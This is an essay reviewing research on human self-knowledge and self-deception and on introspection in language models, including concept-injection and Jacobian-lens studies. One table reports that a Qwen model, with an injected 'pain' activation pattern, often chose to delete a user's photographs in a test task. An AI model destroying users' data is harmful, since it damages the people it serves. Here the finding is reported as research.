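The strongest recent evidence for introspection comes from ordinary choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants in all. In three of them, people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine features such as size or quality of plot. They then said how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the true weights from their choices.

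The reported and estimated weights agreed closely, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate in reporting how they had combined the features. Morris and colleagues also argue that earlier studies of such choices underestimated self-knowledge by assuming that everyone weighed all the features, when only 40% of their participants did.

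Other participants saw all of someone's choices and were paid for accuracy in working out the weights. They did worse than the people who had made the choices. This result directly challenges Nisbett and Wilson because it meets the standard they set for introspection. They could answer that a man who remembers looking only at the rent is recalling what he attended to, which they never denied people can access. But he would then have access to something that largely determined his choice.

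The two sets of results are compatible if people can notice some kinds of influence on their choices better than others. Morris and colleagues tested features that participants could read on a screen and expected to matter. The position of a pair of stockings is neither a feature of the stockings nor a sensible reason to buy them, and people seem much worse at noticing influences of that kind.

Some of the older evidence is also weaker now because the effects that people failed to report may not be reliable. Nisbett and Wilson drew heavily on research into cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. In a typical experiment, people wrote essays opposing their own views and then shifted towards what they had written, especially if they felt free to refuse. When researchers explained the theory, participants typically found it plausible for others but denied that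 it applied to them. *When replication fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the effect of this procedure, and stresses that one failure does not disprove the theory. But if feeling free to refuse made no difference to the essay writers, those who denied that it had changed their views were right.

### A habit of giving reasons

Even the best of these experiments cannot rule out that people sometimes hide motives from themselves. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which participants would have little need to protect their self-esteem. Their results show that people give false explanations even without that need, but do not show what happens when the truth is humiliating.

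A defender of the concealment account can also ask why people give reasons when they could say "I don't know". Perhaps our ancestors lost the trust of others if they couldn't account for their behaviour. Natural selection could then have favoured a habit of producing presentable reasons, and a public-relations module would produce them for harmless choices, such as which stockings to pick, as readily as for behaviour people want to hide, such as adultery.

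This reply fits Nisbett and Wilson's observation that people are usually stumped when asked how they remembered a name, but fluent when asked why they like a person. Others are more likely to judge them for why they like someone. But every culture supplies plenty of explanations for liking people and very few for remembering names, so the difference could arise without any selection for looking good.

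The reply also leaves part of the result unexplained. A habit of giving presentable reasons would account for the shoppers' talk about quality, but not for their overlooking the position of the stockings, which had never benefited them. The concealment account needs the further claim that harmless confabulation helps to protect real secrets. It might do so because people who said "I don't know" only when their motives were shameful would give themselves away, while people who always gave a reason would not arouse suspicion.

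None of the experiments tests this directly. An investigator could repeat the photograph swap after telling half the participants that most people can't explain their preferences and that nobody will think less of them for admitting they can't either. If those participants invented fewer reasons than the others, that would suggest that confabulation partly serves to satisfy an audience. But if they still didn't know what had made one face more attractive than the other, their ignorance would need another explanation.

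## Human evidence: self-deception that serves the person

The shoppers who overlooked the position of the stockings gained almost nothing by doing so. To test whether people ever misread themselves because they benefit from it, experimenters have to vary what people stand to gain and see whether their errors change.

Three claims about self-deception are easily confused. Suppose a salesman thinks he is better at his job than he is. His wish to be good at it may have inflated his opinion of himself, the inflated opinion may help him win customers, and part of his mind may still hold an accurate record of his abilities that he cannot consult. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

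### Is the truth still stored somewhere?

Many people dislike hearing recordings of their own voice. Gur and Sackeim (1979), in *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, used this dislike to look for self-deception. They counted someone as self-deceived only if he held two contradictory beliefs at the same time, was unaware of one of them, and had a motive for being unaware of it.

Gur and Sackeim played fragments of recorded speech to 60 undergraduates, asked whose voice each one was, and measured the electrical conductance of the students' skin, which rises when a person sweats. Students who failed to recognise their own voice often showed the skin response that usually goes with recognising it. In a second experiment, also with 60 students, they first gave some students an experience of success and others an experience of failure. Those who had failed were more likely to miss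 their own voice, while those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's voices. Gur and Sackeim concluded that part of the mind had recognised the voice and that the students had a motive for not noticing.

Gibbins and Douglas (1985), in *Voice recognition and self-deception*, objected that they had obtained almost the same results with voices other than the listener's own. A student has no obvious reason to hide an acquaintance's voice from herself, so a mismatch between what she reports and her skin response doesn't require a motive for self-deception. Gibbins and Douglas also offered other explanations for the studies that varied the motive.

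Mele adds that a skin response is not a belief. The body may have a lower threshold for reacting to a familiar voice than the mind has for identifying it. Similarly, a walker may flinch at a shape in the grass before forming any belief about whether it is a snake.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, gave people a chance to fake a sign of good health. First, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. The experimenters then told them that people have one of two types of heart, and that the type affects how well a person tolerates cold water after exercise. Some students heard that higher tolerance was a sign of a long life, and others that lower tolerance was. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, they put their arms back in the water.

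Most students' tolerance of the cold water changed in the direction they believed was a sign of a healthy heart, although staying in the water for more or less time could not improve anyone's heart. Most also denied having tried to change it. According to the Stanford University News Service, the few who admitted trying had less confidence in the diagnosis. The website Dinámicas Grupales reports that 60% of those who denied trying thought they had the healthier heart, compared with 20% of the nine who admitted it. This suggests that the denial helped to make the good news believable, but the 20% represents only about two people.

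Quattrone and Tversky argued that many of the students believed they had not tried to change their tolerance, but also unconsciously believed that they had. Mele accepts that the students wanted a healthy heart, that this led them to change their tolerance, and that most of the denials were sincere. But he sees no need for the unconscious belief. The students only had to want good news and think that a change in tolerance would provide it. He compares them with a woman called Ann, who goes to law school because she thinks her parents would love her if she were a successful lawyer. She may believe she simply wants to practise law, and have no belief at any level that her parents influenced her.

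Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that motivation is not enough to explain this, because the students manufactured evidence rather than just interpreting it in a biased way. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that whatever shifted the students' tolerance must have registered both the natural level and the faked one. This doesn't seem to follow. A runner may speed up when a crowd cheers without any part of him working out how fast he would have run in silence. Similarly, hope could have made the cold easier to bear, and students who thought low tolerance was healthy may just have had less reason to put up with it.

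Later experiments found similar denials in other tasks. In *Effort denial in self-deception* (2014), by Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman, women changed their tolerance of pain to get good news about the future quality of their skin, but rated their own effort as if they had done the opposite. People did the same when searching for hidden pictures in a supposed test of self-control.

Fernbach and colleagues think people are unsure how much of such a performance they control and take advantage of that uncertainty. A woman who holds out longer can attribute it to her body. This explanation does not rely on a hidden true belief. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, likewise argue that people can treat their own actions as evidence about themselves only when the situation leaves some doubt about whether they chose the result.

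The best evidence of a stored truth comes from a patient whom Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe. A stroke in the right half of his brain had left him apparently unaware of things on his left. When the researchers asked him whether a target was present, he said no to targets on his left much faster than he said no when there was no target. Someone who sees nothing has to keep searching before he can say no, so the patient's speed suggests that part of his brain had found the target. However, this is one patient, and the stroke alone may explain why the information never reached his report, without any motive.

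Evidence for a hidden true belief in healthy people is therefore weak. Even Tversky later moved away from the idea. He told a Stanford colloquium that self-deception is often a failure to pass on information rather than a contradiction between two beliefs, and compared the mind to a company whose accounting department doesn't tell the production department everything it needs to know. On that view, some of the information may still exist, but a self-deceived person doesn't necessarily have a complete and accurate hidden belief.

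### Wanting it to be true

The evidence that motives bias beliefs is much better. Mele describes a 1987 study by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine could give women fibrocystic disease, which the article associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and considerably less convinced than the men. Among the men, who were not at risk from the disease described, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When the reported danger was modest, women who consumed a lot of caffeine were no more sceptical than the other women.

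This is stronger evidence than the well-known surveys in which nearly everyone claims to be above average. In one, 94% of university professors rated themselves as better at their jobs than their average colleague. But each professor may have given most weight to their own strengths. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec point out that even rational inference can lead most people to rate themselves above average.

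Kunda's readers judged an article, not their own minds. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec ran an experiment closer to self-knowledge, in which 85 people judged whether unfamiliar signs looked male or female. In the second part, participants guessed whether the next sign would be male or female before they saw it, and then classified it. They earned money for correct guesses and classifications. The researchers also offered a $40 bonus to the three best guessers in one group and the three best classifiers in the other.

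Suppose a woman called a sign male in the first part. In the second part she guesses that the next sign will be female, and the same sign appears. If she now calls it female, she can feel that she guessed correctly. But her answer cannot make the guess more accurate, and it costs her money if the sign counts as male.

| | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer to match the guess | 18.3% of trials | 23.4% of trials |
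| Changed their answer although the guess had matched it | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |

The second row measures ordinary wavering, since nobody gains from changing an answer that agrees with their guess. The difference between the rows was more than twice as large when people had more reason to want their guesses to be right. Some participants may have misunderstood the rules and thought their own second answer decided whether the guess counted. If so, they were cheating, not deceiving themselves.

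The benefit seems to have depended on the bias staying moderate. The rise in confidence after a confirmed guess was greatest among people who confirmed about 65% of their guesses. The most biased group confirmed 76%, a rate nobody could achieve by guessing blindly, and they were no more confident than people who showed no bias. Their accuracy at classifying the signs also fell from 66.2% to 62.8%. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suspect that these people were partly aware of their self-deception, but did not measure awareness directly.

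The participants had nobody to persuade that a sign was female, and Kunda's coffee drinkers had nobody to persuade that caffeine was safe. So these results fit self-signalling, or simple wishful thinking, at least as well as they fit Trivers's theory. They also concern errors people made on the spot, and don't show that anyone had a long-standing motive they couldn't report.

### Preparing to persuade

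If Trivers is right, people should fool themselves more when they are about to persuade someone else. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, tested this by paying people to persuade others. In the experiment, which Scientific American's *Living a Lie* also describes, 306 online participants watched videos of a man called Mark, stopping whenever they liked, and then wrote about him. Some had to make him sound likeable and others unlikeable, and the videos began with either his good behaviour or his bad behaviour.

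People who had to write essays praising a man named Mark stopped gathering information about him sooner if they saw his good behaviour first. They also came to think better of him, and their essays were more convincing to other people. Because they stopped early, they never gathered the unfavourable evidence they would have had to hide.

But someone who needs material for a flattering speech has a good reason to stop looking once he has enough, even if he has no wish to fool himself. His opinion of Mark may then improve just because he has mostly seen Mark behave well. Smith and colleagues showed that aiming to persuade others can distort what people learn and believe. It is less clear that the distortion happened because it made them more persuasive.

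Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave participants no choice of what to watch. They gave 288 people a 15-question intelligence test and compared each person's score with those of three others. Half then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. The rest did not know about these meetings. Everyone privately estimated the chance that they were in the top two of their group of four, and the payment rule rewarded honest estimates.

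People who expected to persuade someone put their chance at 62.0% on average, and the others put theirs at 57.8%. This difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it lost significance when the researchers excluded one very pessimistic person from the group with nobody to persuade. But when they repeated the experiment with 400 people, they found a somewhat larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4% (p = 0.006). Across both experiments the effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider small.

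Two people in every group of four are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. People with nobody to persuade were already too confident, by 7.8 percentage points in one experiment and 4.4 in the other. The prospect of persuading someone added 4.2 and 6.4 points. Trivers's explanation may account for a substantial part of overconfidence, but people in these experiments were also overconfident when they had nobody to persuade.

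The participants probably believed their estimates, since they gave them privately and were paid for accuracy. The second experiment also tested whether people had raised their estimates to feel less guilty about lying, to enjoy looking forward to good news, or to seem consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for any of these motives. But these results don't show that a more accurate estimate remained somewhere in their minds. Someone who has just finished a hard test may have no settled view of how they did, and the prospect of €15 may influence the first view they form.

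Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that participants were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to have to persuade others. When participants could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways that brought more positive feedback. Von Hippel, who helped devise the theory, worked on both this study and the study of Mark. The experiments by Schwardmann and van der Weele are useful partly because neither of them helped devise it.

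Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied the question outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions. Organisers randomly assign each team to argue for or against a motion, so later differences between the two sides' beliefs cannot come from the views debaters arrived with. Before the debates began, debaters' factual beliefs and attitudes had moved towards their assigned side. Hearing the opposing arguments did little to bring the two sides' views closer together.

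Because sides were assigned at random, this is good evidence that having to argue for a position changes what people believe, but it is weaker evidence for Trivers's theory. Everyone at a debate knows that the speakers did not choose their sides, so judges can learn little from a speaker's sincerity about whether she is right. Debaters might still deceive themselves out of a habit that helps them persuade people elsewhere. But they have also just spent their preparation time thinking of reasons for one side, and those reasons could change their minds without any self-deception.

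Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, asked whether shifts like these involve self-deception at all. Rand's group answered in the title of a later paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025). To separate the explanations, an investigator could have two groups prepare the same arguments and tell only one group that it will have to persuade somebody. If both groups' views shift equally, thinking about the arguments is enough to explain the change, but if the group with an audience shifts further, the audience matters. The intelligence test comes closest to this design, because neither group had arguments to prepare and the people with an audience still became more confident.

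### Whether sincerity persuades

Trivers's theory also requires that self-deceived people be more convincing. Comparing confident people with doubtful ones would not show this, because confident people may also be more attractive or better talkers. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore varied confidence at random. Before the face-to-face meetings, each contestant saw a coloured ball, which had a 75% chance of being black if the contestant was in the top two and a 25% chance otherwise. Luck thus made some people more confident than others with the same result.

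The contestants then sat opposite other participants, who played employers and earned money for judging them accurately. Each contestant said a single sentence stating the chance that he was in the top two, and could give any number he liked. For every percentage point of extra private confidence, employers raised their own estimate by about 0.32 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.57). The figure was still 0.29 after the researchers controlled for the stated number. So something besides the number, perhaps the contestant's face or voice, seems to have persuaded the employers, as Trivers would expect.

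The benefit was small, however. Expecting to persuade someone raised confidence by 4.2 or 6.4 points. At the same rate, this would have raised employers' estimates by only about 1.3 or 2 points, and even that assumes that self-deception works as well as confidence based on real, if unreliable, feedback.

In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. Contestants' confidence had no detectable effect on these employers. This might mean suspicious listeners ignore confidence, but very few contestants in these sessions happened to get misleading feedback, so the researchers could not properly separate confidence from real ability.

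Another experiment also suggests that liars are hard to detect. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, viewers believed true videos 56% of the time and false ones 52% of the time. A self-deceived speaker who was believed as often as an honest one would convince four more people in every hundred than a liar would. That could still add up across many job interviews and quarrels, and natural selection can act on small advantages. But even modest harm from believing something false could outweigh such a small advantage. In *Living a Lie*, Hugo Mercier, who studies human reasoning, doubts that the advantage lasts, because overconfidence may backfire in the long run.

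A few experiments therefore provide some direct evidence that sincere confidence persuades, but they mostly concern how well people did on a test or what they thought of a stranger. None involved a motive, such as a donor's wish for admiration. This is a serious gap because motives are what the concealment account most needs to explain.

### Are the embarrassing states the hidden ones?

If people hide states from themselves to protect their reputations, they should be especially bad at reporting embarrassing ones. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002) tested something close to this in *The Bias Blind Spot*. They described biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure, and asked people how much each one affected themselves and others. People rated themselves as less biased than the average American and their own classmates.

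This looks like concealment, since the error is flattering and people easily see the bias in others. But people did not claim the same superiority when it came to faults they can easily observe in themselves, such as procrastination and fear of public speaking, even though those are embarrassing too. Bias may be harder to admit partly because it is harder to see. People can notice themselves tidying a desk instead of writing a report, but when they judge their own work too kindly, they notice only that it seems good.

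Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007), in *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior*, found that people look for bias in themselves by examining their thoughts, and find none. When they judge other people, they give more weight to behaviour. People trusted their own introspection but not another person's, even when the researchers told them what that person had been thinking. The gap therefore isn't due only to a lack of access to other people's thoughts.

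This suggests that the donor would not judge other donors as generously as he judges himself, even if he heard their kind thoughts. He might dismiss what they told him. Vanity could explain why he trusts himself more, but so could a mistaken theory about how minds work.

Participants who were first taught about that mistake, by learning how much of human judgement happens outside awareness, stopped claiming to be less biased than others. The lesson did not make the admission private or remove its consequences, so this result favours the complexity account. However, the lesson may also have made bias less shameful by presenting it as normal. The participants also admitted only that they were as biased as anyone else, and might still have been unable to say which of their judgements were biased.

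Racial and other prejudices are a harder case, since many people would be ashamed to have them. Psychologists often measure them with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone pairs pictures of a social group with pleasant or unpleasant words. Many psychologists took the gap between people's test results and their stated attitudes to mean that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes.

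Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, asked people to predict their own results on tests of implicit attitudes toward five social groups. Their predictions were surprisingly accurate, even though, as in earlier research, the attitudes they reported on standard questions matched the results poorly. They were about as accurate when the researchers said the test revealed their true attitudes as when they said it revealed associations learned from their culture. One of the four studies suggested that participants knew something about their own reactions beyond what they could guess about people in general.

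People can detect some of their embarrassing reactions by introspection if they are asked the right question. A woman may honestly say that she regards two groups as equals, because that is what she believes on reflection. If she is asked to predict her result on a test of her quick reactions, she consults those reactions and gives a different answer. On this reading, the usual question measured her reflective belief, and neither complexity nor self-deception had hidden the reaction from her.

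A defender of the concealment account can reply that the instructions made disclosure safer, because participants expected the test to reveal their reactions anyway and so had little reason to hide them. But describing the reactions as habits absorbed from the culture, which made them least shameful, did not noticeably improve the predictions, and this counts against shame as the main obstacle. A useful follow-up study would ask people to predict their reactions without expecting to take the test. If their accuracy fell only for the groups they would be most ashamed to dislike, concealment would be the better explanation.

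## Language models: what they can and cannot detect in themselves

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that Claude adds 36 and 59 using parallel routes. One route estimates the answer while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and then add the tens.

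Claude has no evident reason to hide its real method. The method gives the right answer, and developers have no obvious reason to reward a model for concealing it. A simpler explanation is that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying the one and probably very few of how a neural network adds. Claude's explanation resembles the reasons that Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing stockings, since both repeat the explanations people usually give. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache also compare it to choice blindness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*

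A model that cannot describe how it adds might still be able to detect other things about itself. Researchers have tested this using concept injection.

### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether nine Claude models could detect a pattern added to their activations. In one example, the pattern represented text in capital letters. Lindsey told the model that someone might have injected a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. Lindsey added the pattern at one layer on some trials and added nothing on the others.

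Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected no injected thought when nothing was added. When the pattern was added, it said it noticed one that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It said this immediately, before it had written anything from which it could have worked out the concept.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Other models did so less often. Lindsey also warns that the models may have invented the other details in their answers, such as a remark that the thought felt too intense.

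Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness:

- **Accuracy.** The model describes its internal state correctly.
- **Grounding.** The description depends on the state, and would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a neural network because it learned the phrase in training is accurate but not grounded.
- **Internality.** The state influences the description inside the network, and not through text the model has already written.
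- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers that it is in the state before it describes it.

The fourth and last criterion is the hardest to test, since an injected pattern can make a model say "love" even if the model has detected nothing. Lindsey therefore asked the model whether it noticed an unexpected thought, because a bias toward saying "love" does not by itself produce a "yes". But Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence and does not claim to have shown that the models meet the criterion.

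In another experiment, which did not ask the model to introspect, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into one of Opus 4.1's answers, where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to say the word. This ability is useful, but an injected pattern can fool the model, much as a swapped photograph fooled Johansson and colleagues' participants.

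### Detecting that something is unusual

When a model is asked whether it detects an injected concept, a "yes" can be misleading, because the injection may only make the model more inclined to say yes. Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the disturbance*, found this bias in a smaller model, so they instead asked it which of several sentences had received the injection. Lindsey's test also required the model to name the concept, which it could not do just by saying yes.

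Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic*, found that openly available models can often detect that something is wrong without being able to identify which injected concept caused it. Most of one model's wrong guesses were "apple". If that model had partial access to the concept, we would expect some near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". "Apple" looks more like a default guess made without any information about the concept. The result casts doubt on how much information these models have about an injected concept, but not on their ability to detect a disturbance. It also doesn't account for the trials in which Lindsey's models named the right concept.

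*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examines what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true on the same trials, so the models' accuracy cannot show which they were detecting. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In this condition too, four openly available models often said that someone had injected a thought, even when instructed to distinguish injected thoughts from the prompt's influence. This suggests that they detect anything unusual, whatever its source.

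Singh and colleagues do not refute all of Lindsey's claims. They accept that a model needs access to its own activations to detect an injection, because the text is the same whether or not there is an injection. They also could not run their test on Lindsey's models, which may be better at telling the two conditions apart.

Failing to identify the source of a state is also different from failing to detect the state. A dizzy man may not know whether the wine or the boat caused his dizziness, but he can still introspect it. The models may likewise report an odd state correctly but explain its source wrongly.

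Singh and colleagues also object that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Its reports would often be right and would depend on the internal state, but nobody would say that the rule monitors its own mind. They think that introspection in a strong sense requires the model to represent its own state as a state, and that researchers will need to examine the model's internal organisation to find out whether it does. For now, the injection experiments show that some models can use information about their own activations that is not in the text, but not that the models have a general ability to inspect themselves.

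### Knowing more than an outsider

Researchers have started to hold language models to a standard like Nisbett and Wilson's, under which a self-report has to beat an observer's guess.

Ji-An and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into two groups according to the activations each sentence produced in a model. They showed the model some of the sentences with their group labels, then asked it to label new ones. Correct labels don't by themselves show that the model can read its own activations, because many of the sentences described good or bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby "I love you" or "I hate you", and the groups largely followed that difference. Anyone who noticed the difference could have labelled the new sentences.

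Singh and colleagues removed the theme by shuffling the good and bad labels before training the probe that defined the groups. The new groups still depended on the model's activations, but no longer on anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would have been if it had always chosen the more common group. In another version of the experiment, simple classifiers that saw only the input words did at least as well as the model.

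These results remove this experiment's evidence of introspection, but they do not show that the models lack it. The shuffled groups were arbitrary, and people could not report the activity of an arbitrary combination of their own brain cells either. Neither people nor models have had any reason to learn a word for such a state.

Other studies have tested meaningful states. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour and found that a model did this better than a different model with the same information. The model might have predicted its behaviour by simulating itself, just as a woman can predict what she will order by imagining the menu. This gives her an advantage over an outsider, but she does not need to observe how she makes the choice.

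Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision, and the models then reported those weights accurately. The design resembles an experiment by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, who asked people how much the size or rent of a home had influenced them. Because the weights were random, a model could not infer them from what people usually care about. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models may have learned facts about themselves during training and recalled them later, rather than observing the decision as they made it.

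Song and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter standard for introspection, requiring a self-report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They found that some apparent cases of introspection fail this standard.

### A state that models act on but do not name

Injecting "bread" tests whether a model can report a concept that doesn't matter to it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used a pattern of activations with more serious effects. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found this pattern in some models, where it distinguishes descriptions of pain from similar descriptions of fear, sadness and other bad feelings. Whether a model feels anything when the pattern is active is a separate question, so "pain state" here means only that the pattern is active.

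Ferrara added the pattern to three openly available models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, an unemotional push or nothing. The pattern also changed what the models wrote, so a model could have guessed the answer from its own words. To check for this, Ferrara compared each report with one the model gave after reading the same text without the pattern.

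The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Chose to delete a user's photographs when it could have turned on a lamp | 80% of trials with the pain pattern, 29% with a sadness pattern |
| A probe told pain from sadness just before the model answered | At least 99.6% accuracy |
| The model named pain when asked | None of 1,440 trials |
| The model named the injected state after training to do so | 100% of new tasks |

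The two smaller models hardly ever named pain either. In most of these trials, Ferrara removed the pattern before the model answered, although the model could still draw on activations the pattern had altered earlier in the conversation. Leaving the pattern in place made little difference. At about the strength Tagliabue and colleagues had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of its reports.

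At a higher injection strength, one model, Llama, named pain in 38% of its reports about itself, but also in 38% of its judgements about a neutral passage by someone else. The injected pattern seems to have affected everything the model said. Pain was also an especially difficult case. Some models named fear or sadness in themselves more often than in the neutral passage, and injecting joy, calm or "ocean" made one family of models slightly more likely to choose the right word.

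The four steps from state to report help locate the failure. The state exists, since it changes what the model does. Information about the state reaches the point where the model forms its answer, since a probe can read it there. The models also have the concept of pain. When a model without the pattern read the altered answers as someone else's writing, it judged them to express pain in 15% to 79% of trials. The models seem to lack a route that connects information about the state to the words they use about themselves.

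Training can teach a model to report information in its activations. Ferrara trained each model on transcripts whose wording was the same whatever he had injected, so the model could get the right answer only from its activations. The training worked, so the information had not been lost.

But models that had learned to report six patterns, including pain and fear, almost never named five others when the wording was the same as in training. Qwen2.5-7B reported sadness as pain every time. It seems to have learned labels for particular patterns rather than a general way to describe its states. Fonseca Rivera and Africa likewise found that training a model to detect injections helped with new concepts only when their patterns resembled the ones it had trained on.

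Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that ordinary training can also give a model a way to report information in its activations. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Early in training, the information was already present but the model could not report it. A probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the rate for guessing. By the end of that training, before the model was made into an assistant, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

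The same study shows how much these results depend on the method. When Rubin and colleagues altered a later layer, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, so a model that fails to report one injection may still succeed with another. A probe could also find the altered sentence at above-chance rates in an untrained network with random weights, so a successful probe shows only that the information is present.

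Ferrara's results are therefore consistent with a missing connection between the internal state and the report, as the complexity account would predict, but the connection could also exist and be blocked. The models' usual answer may be partly a trained habit, since many assistants learn to say that they have no feelings. Ferrara tested models from which Tagliabue and colleagues had removed that denial, and these models still hardly ever named pain. He did not test whether something resembling a refusal was suppressing the report. Lindsey found that some models did better on introspective tasks when their training had discouraged refusals.

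### The part that a model can report

If only some of the information in a model reaches its reports, researchers should be able to tell which information does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) try to do this for Claude in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds activation patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

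Let *h* stand for the activations at some layer. A small change in *h* passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activations, which determine the next word. A table of numbers called a Jacobian records how much each final activation changes for a small change in each number in *h*. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 text samples to get one table, *J*, for each layer. They then calculated

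word scores = *W* × norm(*J* × *h*),

where "norm" is a standard rescaling and *W* is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for every word. The words with the highest scores are the ones that *h* disposes the model to say.

Averaging a pattern's effect across texts helps distinguish a pattern that generally makes the model more likely to produce a word from one that does so only in a particular text. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pattern raises the score of "spider" by 5, 6 and 7 in three texts. Its average effect is 6, so it counts as a pattern for "spider". Another pattern that raises the score by 6 in one text and lowers it by 3 in the other two has an average effect of zero, so it does not count.

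Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that a few such patterns can account for. About 25 patterns are active at a time, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. At least 90% of the variation therefore lies outside what this method identifies as reportable.

That small part has a large effect on reports. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model said it. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said "rugby". They also made patterns for concepts without using the lens, and divided each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Although the inside part made up only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variation, swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials,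 compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

Reports of injected concepts depend on the same activity. Some parts of a model, called attention heads, copy information from one place in the text to another. Gurnee and colleagues switched off the 1% of heads that seemed to specialise in copying J-space patterns, and reports of injected concepts fell from 54% of trials to 9%. Switching off other heads did not lower the rate. This is the most direct evidence so far of a particular route from internal states to reports. A useful next step would be to test whether Ferrara's pain pattern fails to enter this route.

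### What a model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues next removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still write fluently, classify the mood of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage. But in the most severe version of the test, its accuracy on questions that needed two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. It also became worse at summarising and at writing sonnets than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

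On school maths problems, the model lost far less accuracy when it could write out its working step by step than when it had to answer straight away. Similarly, people who lose track of a sum in their heads can often do it on paper.

Even simple information can stay outside the J-space. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed length, it has to track how many characters it has used, but the lens shows no numbers. If someone asks for the length of a line, numbers appear and the model answers correctly. The count was therefore not hidden, and it was neither too complicated to report nor embarrassing. It seems to have stayed out of the J-space because the task didn't require it there, as the argument from lack of demand would predict.

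A model can have information in the J-space and still do some tasks without using it from there. While Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, researchers swapped the J-space pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model said the passage was in French when asked about its language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. A model's report can therefore be wrong about information that another part of the model is using correctly.

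The addition example may have a similar explanation. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49. These are results, or contents in Nisbett and Wilson's sense. The lens does not show how the model added 4 to 17, and that process may never take a form the model can put into words.

Removing J-space patterns also made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, though they stayed fluent. The same happened when it described someone opening a letter from a long-lost friend, so the J-space seems to support talk about experience in general. The result gives no special reason to think Claude's descriptions of its own experience are accurate.

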